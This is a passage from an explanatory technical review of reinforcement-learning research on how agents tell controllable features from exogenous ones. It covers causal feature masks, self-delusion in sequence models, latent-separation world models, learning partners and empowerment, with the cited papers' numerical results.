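| reacher_hard | 100 | 8 | 9 | 907 | 925 |
| cartpole_swingup (5) | 50 | 725 | 161 | 834 | 821 |
| finger_spin (9) | 50 | 365 | 4 | 587 | 775 |
| hopper_hop (15) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The clearest result is on reacher_hard, where a simulated arm has to reach a small target. With 100 distractors, the agent scored 8 using the full observation, 907 using the mask and 925 using the oracle version. Liu and colleagues report that their method performed as well as the oracle in 11 of the 12 settings, all except finger_spin. The 11 include hopper_hop, where even the oracle hardly learned anything.

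Filtering did not always help. On walker_walk with 50 distractors, the agent given the full observation scored 902, more than with either the mask or the oracle version. This is probably partly chance, since the distractors did not affect the task and the oracle's scores varied widely between runs. Still, it shows that an agent with 24 genuine readings could perform well despite 50 irrelevant ones. In a further set of runs, performance on reacher_hard, which has only six genuine readings, had already collapsed with 24 distractors. The ratio of distractors to genuine readings therefore predicts the damage better than the number of distractors does.

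The masks were accurate, with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.95. The mask also raised the score of a different learning algorithm, TD3, from 142 to 734 on walker_walk with 100 distractors.

Liu and colleagues also tested a selector based on a multi-step inverse model, the kind of model that AC-State uses. It inferred an action from observations three steps apart and ranked each number by how much the error rose without it. On reacher_hard with 50 distractors, two of the six numbers it selected were distractors, so it left out two of the six genuine readings, and the agent scored only 28. The missing readings are a more likely cause of the failure than the included distractors, which Liu and colleagues blame. The new method's mask also included about one distractor on this task in the hard condition, but it kept all six readings and the agent scored 907.

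### A hidden cause and partial control

None of these distractors shared a hidden cause with the actions, so Liu and colleagues ran a separate test with a confounder. They added 12 more distractors and a slowly changing hidden signal. The signal could disturb the agent's actions, drive the 12 distractors, or do both, and only the last case creates confounding. The table gives the average F1 scores of the masks on three tasks.

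| Method | Signal affects neither | Actions only | Distractors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Boundary Discovery | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Multi-step inverse model | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.733 |
| Mutual information | 0.919 | 0.724 | 0.919 | 0.403 |
| Conditional selector | 0.498 | 0.456 | 0.499 | 0.455 |

With confounding, the mutual-information selector selected 8.5 of the 12 distractors on average. Its score had already fallen from 0.919 to 0.724 when the signal disturbed only the actions, so confounding accounts for only part of the drop. The conditional selector did badly in every column, so confounding cannot be its main problem. The inverse model's results are clearer evidence of the effect of confounding, because most of its decline occurs in the last column.

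Another test used quantities that the agent controls only in part. Liu and colleagues added numbers that followed

*x*′ = α *g*(*s*, *a*) + (1 − α) *z*,

where *g* depends on the state and the action, and *z* fluctuates independently. With α at 0, the method correctly rejected all the added numbers. With α at about 0.05, it found all of them on both tasks tested. Liu and colleagues describe the test as a graded detector, but the mask is not graded. It gives a 1 both to a number that the agent barely influences and to one that it controls completely.

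### What the method assumes

Liu and colleagues state four assumptions:

- Each number is either fully causal or fully exogenous. The test of partial control relaxes this assumption.
- The experimenter can override the agent's actions. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would need protection from its own random movements.
- What causes what stays the same while the agent collects its data.
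- Every causal path changes some probability, and the chosen measurement can detect that change.

The default measurement violates the last assumption when, for example, an action raises a temperature reading by a constant amount without changing its fluctuations, because the average change between readings stays the same. Liu and colleagues constructed six such quantities for each of three tasks, and the default test found at most 7% of them. They found all of them by adding a second test that compares average levels, though this usually reduces precision slightly when no such quantities are present. They recommend using both tests if the effects are unknown.

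The error correction also let too many distractors through. In the experiments with the hidden signal, they made up 8.7% of the selected numbers instead of the intended 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee can fail when the tests depend on each other in certain ways, and the imitation distractors may have created such dependence. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction removed the false discoveries but lowered recall from 0.975 to 0.954.

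The method also depends on what its input numbers measure. A single pixel in a camera image may show the arm at one moment and the wall at the next, so testing pixels one by one would reveal little about the arm. Liu and colleagues suggest applying the test to the features of a learned encoder, but their experiments use only sensor readings.

### A model that treats its own choices as evidence

Confounding can also mislead an agent about what it can infer from its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A sequence model trained on records of an expert can act by choosing the action it predicts the expert would take. That action then becomes part of the sequence the model uses to make its next prediction.

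Ortega and colleagues give an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so every opened box in the training data contains the prize. The data show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the real probability is one half. In this error, which they call self-delusion, the model treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if the choice had been made with the expert's knowledge.

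Observing the results may not correct the error. Suppose there are two levers, and the better one pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%. The expert knows which is better and pulls it 90% of the time. A model that considers both levers equally likely to be the better one pulls lever 1 and gets nothing. If it treats its own pull as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of lever 1 by

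(0.9/0.1) × (0.25/0.75) = 9 × 1/3 = 3.

The first factor comes from the choice and the second from the failure. The correct calculation leaves out the first factor, so the odds fall to one third of what they were. If the model keeps pulling lever 1 and keeps getting nothing, its estimates develop as follows:

| Failed pulls of lever 1 | Probability that lever 1 is better, if the model counts its choices as evidence | Correct probability |
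|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

Every failure raises the deluded model's confidence that it chose well. Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five levers, running each method three times for 20 pulls. When the model counted its choices as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong lever. In one, the model pulled the same lever 19 times and won only five of its 20 pulls. When it did not count its choices, all three runs moved towards the best lever.

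### The proposed remedy

Let θ stand for what the expert knows and the model does not, such as which lever is better. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the deluded and the correct updates are

P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) P(*a* | θ) P(*o* | θ, *a*),

P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) P(*o* | θ, *a*).

The correct approach is to treat a model's action as an intervention, so the model learns from the action's results but not from the fact that it chose the action. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the role of the efference copy in animals.

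A neural network does not normally calculate these formulas explicitly, so it has to learn the correct update through training. Ortega and colleagues propose a method called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done in that situation, and the training loss is −log P(expert's action). The sequence then continues with the model's action instead of the expert's. The model learns to predict observations through ordinary training on what actually happened. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum in this way treats its own past actions as interventions.

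This remedy requires an expert who can respond during training. Recordings are not enough, because they show only what followed the expert's action, not what would have followed the model's. Even if another recording begins with the model's action, it may come from a situation with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. They also note that the delusion disappears if there is no hidden confounder, and matters little if the observations reveal almost everything the expert knew.

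Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a remedy that does not require the expert to stay. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on games in which an expert opens a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game, while the other five changed and only the expert knew them. The trained model predicted that its own guesses would open the lock, as the expert's had. The researchers then retrained it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. A measure of the gap between the predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining had not given it the secret part of the code.

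### Tests on language models

In a conversation, a language model receives its own earlier words and the user's words as one text. The designed boundary between its actions and its observations may be just a few markers showing who wrote what. Ortega and colleagues argued that a model that ignores the difference between actions and observations will delude itself. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses a paper's author is "Maxwell" and then treats its own sentence as evidence for the guess. More recent experiments have tested related behaviour in language models, but none reproduces the setup with an expert's hidden knowledge.

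In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it. In most conditions, the model also received advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer came from information the model already had, so seeing it again should not have raised the model's confidence.

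This looks like self-delusion, but Ortega and colleagues attribute that error to treating one's own output like anyone else's, and Gemma distinguished between the two. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another model, showing it had no significant effect on the rate of change (31.3% versus 33.2%). Gemma's error was to give extra weight to its own answer when it should have given it none. Clear evidence could still override this tendency. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, the model corrected it 74.5% of the time.

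Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted errors in models' records of their own work. At each turn, a model had to look up a number and add it to a running total, and the researchers scored only whether the new step was right. The more errors they planted in the earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters showed this effect, although they were almost perfect after an error-free history. One possible explanation is that, in human writing, a page full of mistakes suggests a careless author who will make more of them. A model trained to continue such writing might therefore continue its own error-filled record with more errors.

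Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, which would fit Douglas and colleagues' finding about retraining. The second is that the models received their earlier answers without the reasoning behind them, and did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier history also reduced the effect in models without written reasoning, so the reasoning models may have avoided it without learning to treat their own outputs differently.

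A model's own written reasoning can mislead it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning about a move on a grid and inserted a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. The agent switched to that move in every case where it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Comparison with a neutral sentence suggested that the content of the inserted sentence caused most of the effect. The sentence was also worded as if it came from another look at the grid, so the agent had some reason to trust it. But the agent was treating a line in its own reasoning as evidence about the grid, which had not changed.

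## Things the agent cannot control but must still represent

AC-State could discard the colour of a robot's blocks even when the colour determines which block earns the reward. A traffic light causes the same problem for a driver. The driver can see this light, unlike the hidden one in the first section, but can't affect when it changes. The light also doesn't physically stop the car, since the driver can go through on red. It is therefore exogenous under AC-State's definition, even though the driver needs it to decide whether to brake.

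Controllability and relevance are separate properties. A feature is relevant if it affects the reward and therefore the best action, whether or not the agent can change it. All four combinations occur on an ordinary road:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The car's speed | The volume of its radio |
| Exogenous | The traffic light | An advertising screen beside the road |

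Some uncontrollable features matter because they change what the agent can do. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) gives the example of an agent beside a door that is locked or open at random. The same actions lead to both situations, but the agent can do much more if the door is open. An objective based on control can therefore favour including the state of the door in the agent's representation. It doesn't favour including a traffic light, which changes the value of a driver's options but not the options themselves.

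Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, acknowledge this limitation in their own controllability-based method. If the observation includes a goal that the agent must reach, the representation leaves the goal out because the agent cannot move it. They address this by letting later training on rewards modify the representation. But Bastankhah and colleagues note that a representation built around one task's reward may discard features that another task requires.

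### A study of the two properties

The preprint *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) varies controllability and relevance separately in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA's encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, the latent, and its predictor estimates the next latent from the current one. Because a JEPA never has to rebuild the image, it can ignore details it cannot predict, such as moving leaves. It could also lose a light that changed unpredictably.

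The main environment, QuadrantEnv, produces 12 × 12 pixel images with a wavy background that shifts in a regular pattern. A 3 × 3 patch in one corner shows a single bit. In the controllable versions, the agent's action changes the bit. In the exogenous versions, the bit keeps its value with probability *p* at each step, regardless of the action. In the relevant versions, the agent earns a reward of 1 when its action matches the current bit.

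The probability *p* sets how predictable the bit is. At *p* = 0.5, each new value is a coin toss, so the current value carries no information about the next one. At *p* = 0.9 it carries about 0.53 bits, and at *p* = 1 it carries one bit. The bit determines the reward at every setting, so an encoder that loses it at *p* = 0.5 but keeps it at *p* = 1 is responding to predictability rather than relevance to the reward.

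Pendharkar set *p* to 0.5 for the main experiments and compared six objectives, all with the same encoder architecture:

- Reconstruction rebuilds the image from the latent.
- Plain JEPA predicts the next latent.
- Action-conditioned JEPA also gives the predictor the agent's action.
- Controllability-based JEPA adds an inverse model.
- The inverse-dynamics variant also infers actions, and served to test how much the choice of actions matters.
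- Reward-grounded JEPA adds a training signal from reward labels.

After training, Pendharkar froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to read the bit from the latent. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the latent's numbers. Random guessing is right half the time, and Pendharkar counts the bit as retained if the probe's accuracy is at least 0.75. The table gives accuracies averaged over three training runs.

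| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Action-conditioned JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informed actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
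| Reward-grounded JEPA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the traffic-light case. All four predictive objectives without rewards left this bit near chance, at 0.51 to 0.52, including the inverse-dynamics variant, which scored 0.52 with random actions. Reward-grounded JEPA reached 1.00 and was the only objective that kept all the relevant bits and no others. Reconstruction kept every bit, including the irrelevant ones.

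The 1.00 for inverse dynamics comes from data in which the agent usually chose the best action. The best action depended on the bit, so knowing the bit helps to infer which action the agent took. The same dependence could draw the attention mask to a skull in the Atari games, but here it preserves the bit, which the agent needs to choose the best action.

Plain and action-conditioned JEPA lost the bit even when the agent controlled it, so their failure in the table's last column is not specific to exogenous features. The result for controllability-based JEPA is also weak evidence, because its 0.67 averages one run that reached 1.00 and two that stayed near chance. The clearest contrast is between objectives that use the reward and those that don't.

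Pendharkar ruled out two simpler explanations. The encoders that lost the bit had not collapsed to a nearly constant output, because they still represented a lot of other variation in the images. Nor was the latent too small, since enlarging plain JEPA's from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised its accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. In another environment, turning the knob from 0.5 to 1 raised accuracy from 0.61 to 1.00, which supports the explanation based on predictability.

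Labeling a small fraction of transitions with rewards was enough to recover the bit. With 1% labeled, the probe's accuracy was 0.72. At 2% it was 0.77, which passed the retention threshold, and at 5% it reached 1.00. Rewards help because predicting whether an action will match the bit requires knowing the bit.

In a small gridworld, the four reward-free predictive objectives scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and the reward-grounded one again scored 1.00. The experiments used tiny synthetic images and only three runs per setting. They show that the failure can happen, but Pendharkar did not test natural video or large pretrained models, so the results don't show how often it happens there.

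### Storing both parts separately

Reward labels can tell an encoder what to keep, but they don't separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't. Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, designed an encoder with one compartment, *z*ᶜ, for controllable features and another, *z*ᵘ, for uncontrollable ones. Its training combines four terms:

- A forward model predicts the next *z*ᶜ from both compartments and the action. It needs *z*ᵘ because walls, for example, determine whether a step succeeds. Its errors do not adjust *z*ᵘ, which discourages the encoder from putting controllable features there.
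- Another forward model predicts the next *z*ᵘ from *z*ᵘ alone. Anything that depended on the action would make this prediction worse.
- A contrastive term pushes the latents of different observations apart. Without it, the encoder could make both predictions perfect by giving every observation the same latent.
- An adversarial term trains a network to work out *z*ᵘ from *z*ᶜ, and trains the encoder to prevent this. Otherwise a falling ball could end up in *z*ᶜ as well, since it is just as predictable with the action as without it.

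With four fixed mazes, the encoder used two numbers in *z*ᶜ for the agent's position and one number in *z*ᵘ for the wall layout. In a catching game, *z*ᶜ tracked the paddle and *z*ᵘ tracked the falling ball.

Kooi and colleagues then rewarded the agent for reaching a key in mazes generated at random from more than 25 million possible layouts. An agent that used the pretrained encoder did about as well as one whose encoder learned from the reward throughout. When the agent with the pretrained encoder also planned three steps ahead, it did better than either agent without planning. The planner predicted only *z*ᶜ and held *z*ᵘ fixed, which works because walls don't move. In the catching game, the planner would also have to predict how the ball moves.

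Replacing the first forward model with an inverse model led to poor performance. When several actions leave the agent in place, as at the wall of the corridor, an inverse model cannot determine which one was taken, but a forward model can still correctly predict the effect of each.

The evidence for the separation is mostly visual. Kooi and colleagues chose settings by inspecting plots of the latents and set the size of each compartment by hand. They also expect controllability to be a matter of degree in more complex environments. Walls and falling balls are also predictable, so they are easier to keep in the representation than Pendharkar's coin-toss bit. Keeping that bit would increase the second forward model's error, but the contrastive term would favour keeping it, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

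### Predicting the other cars before acting

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, applied a similar separation to simulated driving. Their system, Iso-Dream++, which extends their 2022 Iso-Dream, learns a world model (a simulator made of neural networks) and trains its policy on experience the model generates. One branch of the model predicts the next controllable state *s* from the current *s* and the action. A second predicts the next uncontrollable state *z* from the current *z* alone, and a third stores whatever stays the same. Together, the branches must reproduce the camera image and predict the reward, while an inverse model infers the action from changes in *s*.

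The separation is useful because the agent can predict *z* before it has decided what to do. Iso-Dream++ predicts where the other cars will be over the next five steps and stacks these states in a matrix *Z*. It then computes

*e* = softmax(*s Z*ᵀ) *Z* + *s*.

The softmax gives more weight to the future states that match the agent's current state most closely, and the policy chooses an action from *e*.

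In the original Iso-Dream, the action-conditioned branch sometimes learned everything and the action-free branch learned almost nothing. An inverse model alone doesn't prevent this, which is also why AC-State needs a bottleneck. Pan and colleagues therefore had the new system predict the results of opposite actions from the same state, such as steering left and right. Training pushes the resulting values of *s* apart and those of *z* together.

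In the driving test, run in the CARLA simulator, the agent had to get as far as possible along a motorway among 30 other vehicles. After 500,000 steps, Iso-Dream++ had an average return of about 60. DreamerV2, which mixes everything into one state, reached about 10. Denoised-MDP, which treats information as useful only if it is both controllable and relevant, reached about 25. Iso-Dream++ did significantly worse without its predictions of *z*. This is better evidence that the other cars matter than the comparison between systems, which differ in other ways as well.

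The learned boundary did not follow the edges of objects. The camera was on the car's roof, so steering moved the whole image, and the action-conditioned branch learned mainly the mountains and trees. The action-free branch learned mainly the other cars, although their movement on the screen depended partly on the agent's steering.

The agent can't tell from the separation whether *z* is relevant. Pan and colleagues decided this themselves for each set of tasks. They gave the policy access to *z* for driving, but withheld it when the simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite moved in front of unrelated videos. On one of those tasks, standing on one leg, Iso-Dream++ scored 877, compared with 472 for the best system from another group.

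### Influence that exists only at moments

Another car mostly drives as it would without the agent, but it may brake if the agent pulls into its lane. In air hockey, the puck usually slides across the table regardless of what the agent is doing, but its direction depends on the agent when the agent hits it. The agent doesn't control the opponent, but the opponent may adapt its play to the agent's behaviour. The car, the puck and the opponent are exogenous most of the time, but AC-State's definition of exogenous allows no exceptions.

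Pan and colleagues handle such moments with a dependency gate. A small network takes *s* and *z* and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.5, the gate stays closed and the model predicts the next *z* from *z* alone. Otherwise the gate opens and the prediction also uses *s*. When the agent plans, the gate can affect only the first of the five predicted steps, because the later values of *s* depend on actions the agent hasn't chosen yet.

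In the examples Pan and colleagues show, an agent without the gate stays behind the car in front in heavy traffic, because its model doesn't predict that other drivers will slow down to let it in. With the gate, it overtakes. They credit the gate with much of the new system's improvement over Iso-Dream in CARLA. But the comparison they describe removes both the gate and the training on opposite actions, so it doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

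### Other agents that learn

Other drivers may also change how readily they yield. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, analyses games with fixed rules in which several agents learn, from the point of view of one of them. Suppose there is one other agent, which takes action *b* in state *s* with probability π(*b* | *s*). If π stays fixed during an episode, the first agent can treat the other as part of its environment, with the transition rule

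*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b *P*₀(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) π(*b* | *s*),

where *P*₀ is the rule of the game. Malenfant proves that this environment gives the agent exactly the same distribution of experiences and the same expected reward as the game does.

When the other agent learns, π changes, and *P* changes with it. If another driver used to let the agent merge 90% of the time and now does so only 60%, the agent's environment has changed, although the road and the rules have not. Malenfant describes this as the boundary between agent and world moving. The designed boundary stays in place, since the agent has the same actions, observations and rewards, but the learned boundary can become outdated.

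In the paper's main test environment, the Switch–Rock Corridor, a gate on the upper route lets the agent through only while its partner holds a switch and a rock is still in place. The lower route opens only after the partner clears the rock. If the partner stops holding the switch, "forward" no longer moves the agent at the upper gate, so the agent can no longer control its position there. When both agents learned for 8,000 episodes, their preferred route changed about 126 times on average. Only the start and the goal were on every successful route.

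Malenfant also derives how long a step, such as entering the upper route, is certain to remain common among successful episodes. Let *m* be the margin by which its share of those episodes exceeds a chosen threshold, *p*₀ the initial chance of success, and *H* − 1 the maximum number of moves in an episode. If each update changes the partner's action probabilities by at most *cη*, where η is its learning rate, the share stays at or above the threshold for at least

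*m p*₀ / (*cη*(*H* − 1))

updates, rounded down. With a margin of 0.1, a success rate of 0.5, ten moves and a change of at most 0.001 per update, this guarantees only five updates. Halving the learning rate doubles the guarantee to ten. In the corridor, a step on the upper route fell below the threshold after 127.9 updates on average with a learning rate of 0.25, and after 9.6 updates with a learning rate of 4. A partner that stops learning may never push it below the threshold.

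A plan can fail more often even if its steps remain common in successful episodes. As the partner held the switch less often, the success rate of a fixed plan fell from 100% to 10%, although every successful episode still used the upper route.

The formula for *P* assumes that the agent observes the full state and that its partners do not learn during an episode. An air-hockey opponent who adapts mid-game violates this unless the state includes what the opponent has learned. Evidence from more complex games is also limited. In eight pairings with learning partners in the game Level-Based Foraging, a falling share of successes that followed a familiar route predicted later failures better than falling rewards did. But Malenfant chose this measure after the one originally planned had predicted failures less well than falling rewards did.

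## Empowerment as a measure of control

Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it as a goal that might suit any animal or robot. A bacterium that finds sugar, a chimpanzee that rises in its group and a person who earns money all gain options. The paper's rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

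### Actions as messages

The definition comes from the theory of communication, in which a channel carries messages from a sender to a receiver and may garble them on the way. Here the message is a sequence of *n* actions, *A*, and the receiver is the agent's own sensor, which gives the reading *S*′ after the last action. The mutual information between the two is

*I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*′),

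where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone looks at the reading, and *H*(*A* | *S*′) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose an agent presses one of two keys with equal probability, and a lamp is meant to show which. If the lamp is always right, it carries 1 bit. If it is right three times in four, it carries 0.19 bits, and if it is right half the time, it carries none.

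Empowerment is the largest value that *I*(*A*; *S*′) can take over all ways of choosing the action sequences, which is known in engineering as the channel capacity. It therefore describes what the agent could do rather than what it does. Because the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, without reacting to its sensors, each action is an intervention. No hidden common cause, such as a traffic light, can then make the actions and the sensor reading vary together.

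In the five-cell corridor, an agent with three actions has nine possible sequences of two steps:

| Starting cell | Cells within reach | Information if all nine sequences are equally likely | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (middle) | 1 to 5 | 2.20 bits | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 1.89 bits | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| 1 (end) | 1 to 3 | 1.35 bits | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |

Mohamed and Rezende (2015) prove in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that when the outcome of every action sequence is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The agent reaches this value by making the outcomes equally likely. Five of the nine sequences from cell 1 end back in cell 1, so the agent has to choose each of those five less often than the others. Adding the position of the car beside the corridor to the sensor reading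 would change none of these figures, because the car makes the future more varied but its position carries no information about the agent's actions.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows why empowerment is defined as the maximum information an agent's actions can carry about their results. If 99 of the agent's 100 actions have the same result and the last has a different one, choosing among them with equal probability gives only about 0.08 bits. The empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can produce two different results.

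### Evolving sensors and actuators

Klyubin and colleagues first used empowerment to design agents rather than to guide them. Their simulated agent moved on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre, and the signal weakened with the square of the distance. The agent's sensor sampled the signal at several points around the agent and identified the point where it was strongest. At each step the agent could stay in place or move to one of the four neighbouring cells.

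An evolutionary algorithm added and removed sampling points, up to 20 per sensor, and kept the sensors that gave the highest four-step empowerment. A small penalty for each point favoured simpler sensors. In a second experiment, the actions evolved and the sensor was fixed. Its 16 possible readings gave the rough direction of the source. The agent could have up to ten actions, each moving it at most four cells horizontally and four vertically.

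| Starting position (source at 0, 0) | Empowerment with the evolved sensor | Empowerment with the evolved actions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.32 bits | 4.00 bits |
| (10, 0) | 4.32 bits | 4.00 bits |
| (10, 10) | 3.91 bits | 4.00 bits |
| (20, 0) | 3.25 bits | 2.81 bits |
| (20, 10) | 2.86 bits | 2.81 bits |
| (20, 20) | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |

Four single-cell moves can take the agent to 41 different cells, which would give an empowerment of log₂ 41, or 5.36 bits. But a sensor with 20 sampling points has only 20 possible readings, which limits empowerment near the source to log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The sensors that evolved near the source measured roughly how far the agent had moved from it and in which direction, while those that evolved farther away measured only the direction.

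Near the source, four evolved actions were enough to reach 4 bits, the limit for a sensor with 16 readings. Farther out, the agent could not move far enough in four steps to change the direction of the source much, and evolution kept only two or three actions. With longer jumps allowed, the agent reached 4 bits at all six positions. Empowerment thus depends on the sensors, the actions and the place, and the designed boundary between agent and environment fixes the first two.

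### What the total leaves out

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) measures how a box changes an agent's empowerment on a grid. Without the box, an agent that can stay or move to a neighbouring cell can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers the value to as little as 5.86 bits nearby. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about more than 200 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent cannot sense the pushable box's position, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as it is without the box.

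An agent that moved towards higher empowerment would therefore approach a box that it could see and push. Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated taxi, whose three-step empowerment rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, near the destination. Both places matter for the taxi's job, although nobody had told the agent what the job was.

Empowerment is therefore useful for ranking situations, but it does not identify which features the agent controls. The 7.79 bits combine the agent's position and the box's, with no way to separate the two. An agent that could not move but could set a lamp to any of five brightness levels would have 2.32 bits of empowerment, the same as an agent in the middle of the corridor.

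A designer could calculate the information for each part of the observation separately. In the corridor, this correctly separates the agent's cell, which has 2.32 bits, from the car, which has none. But the method fails when the agent's influence shows only in a combination of parts. Suppose the agent presses "heads" or "tails" while a coin falls at random. One display shows the coin, and another shows whether the agent's choice matched it. Each display alone carries 0 bits about the choice, but together they reveal it completely.

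The agent may also be wrong about its own empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, distinguish the actual value, which depends on the agent's body and surroundings, from the agent's estimate, which also depends on its model of the world. The estimate can be correct even when the learned boundary is completely wrong. Suppose an agent learned from the record of the person who could see the traffic light. It would estimate its one-step empowerment in cell 5 at 1 bit, all of it from the car, because the car moved exactly when she pressed "right". The actual value is also 1 bit, but it comes from the agent's ability to go left or stay in the cell.

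### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

The standard exact method for computing empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences, then repeatedly raises the probability of those whose outcomes differ most from the average. It must evaluate every sequence, and five actions over five steps make 3,125. It also needs the probability of every outcome, which an agent that learns from a camera does not have.

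Mohamed and Rezende replaced the exact value with a lower bound that a neural network can learn. Their decoder, *q*, is an inverse model that infers the whole action sequence from the first and last states. The bound is

*I*(*A*; *S*′) ≥ *H*(*A*) + E[log₂ *q*(*A* | *s*, *S*′)],

where *s* is the starting state and E is the average over the agent's experience. The two sides are equal only if the decoder gives every sequence its true probability. Training alternates between improving the decoder and shifting the agent's choices towards sequences that the decoder can recognise. Another network then learns to estimate the empowerment of a state directly.

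The bound's error can vary from place to place, so a place that the agent knows poorly can look less empowering than it is. Suppose that in the middle of the corridor the agent uses five sequences equally often, one for each cell it can reach. A perfect decoder gives the correct value of 2.32 bits, but one that assigns the correct sequence a probability of 0.6 gives log₂ 5 + log₂ 0.6 = 1.58 bits. If the decoder is perfect at the end of the corridor, it gives the same 1.58 bits there, and the agent has no reason to prefer the middle.

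Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates of empowerment with exact values in small rooms with up to 400 states. The agent had five actions and planned five steps ahead, and the decoder learned from images of 20 × 20 pixels. The estimated and exact values were highest in the same places, such as the centre of a large room. In an environment with two rooms, the correlation between them was 1.00 and *R*² was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked the positions correctly but were less accurate as absolute values.

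In worlds too large for the exact method, the agent walled itself off from flowing lava and learned to escape a predator. In a world where a key opened a door, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. There were no exact values to check these results against, so the only evidence for them is that the behaviour looks sensible.

Many agents instead receive a reward at every step for actions that an inverse model can recognise. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this adds another source of error. The average reward cannot exceed the information that the agent's current behaviour carries, which cannot exceed its empowerment. Single-step rewards can also miss joint effects. In Belikov's example, a light comes on only if two successive actions differ. With random actions, neither action alone gives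 any information about the light, but together they determine it and carry 1 bit.

When movements are continuous, empowerment can be infinite. This happens, for example, if an agent can turn a dial to any angle and read the result perfectly. Jung and colleagues therefore added a little random noise to each outcome, which also resembles the limited precision of real sensors. If the dial settings and the noise both follow normal distributions, and the standard deviation of the settings is ten times that of the noise, the reading carries 3.33 bits of information about the setting. If it is a hundred times as large, the reading carries 6.64 bits. The absolute value of empowerment depends on the noise level the designer chooses, but the agent can still compare situations with the same noise.

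Such comparisons are enough to balance a pendulum. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), an agent learned to swing one up without external reward, because it had the most influence over the pendulum in the upright position. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) reports the same result using a simpler approximation. Its agents pushed with full force for 10 to 13 seconds, then held the pendulum upright with very small forces. Maximising empowerment happens to produce the behaviour an engineer would normally want here, but it would not work if the goal were to keep the pendulum hanging still.

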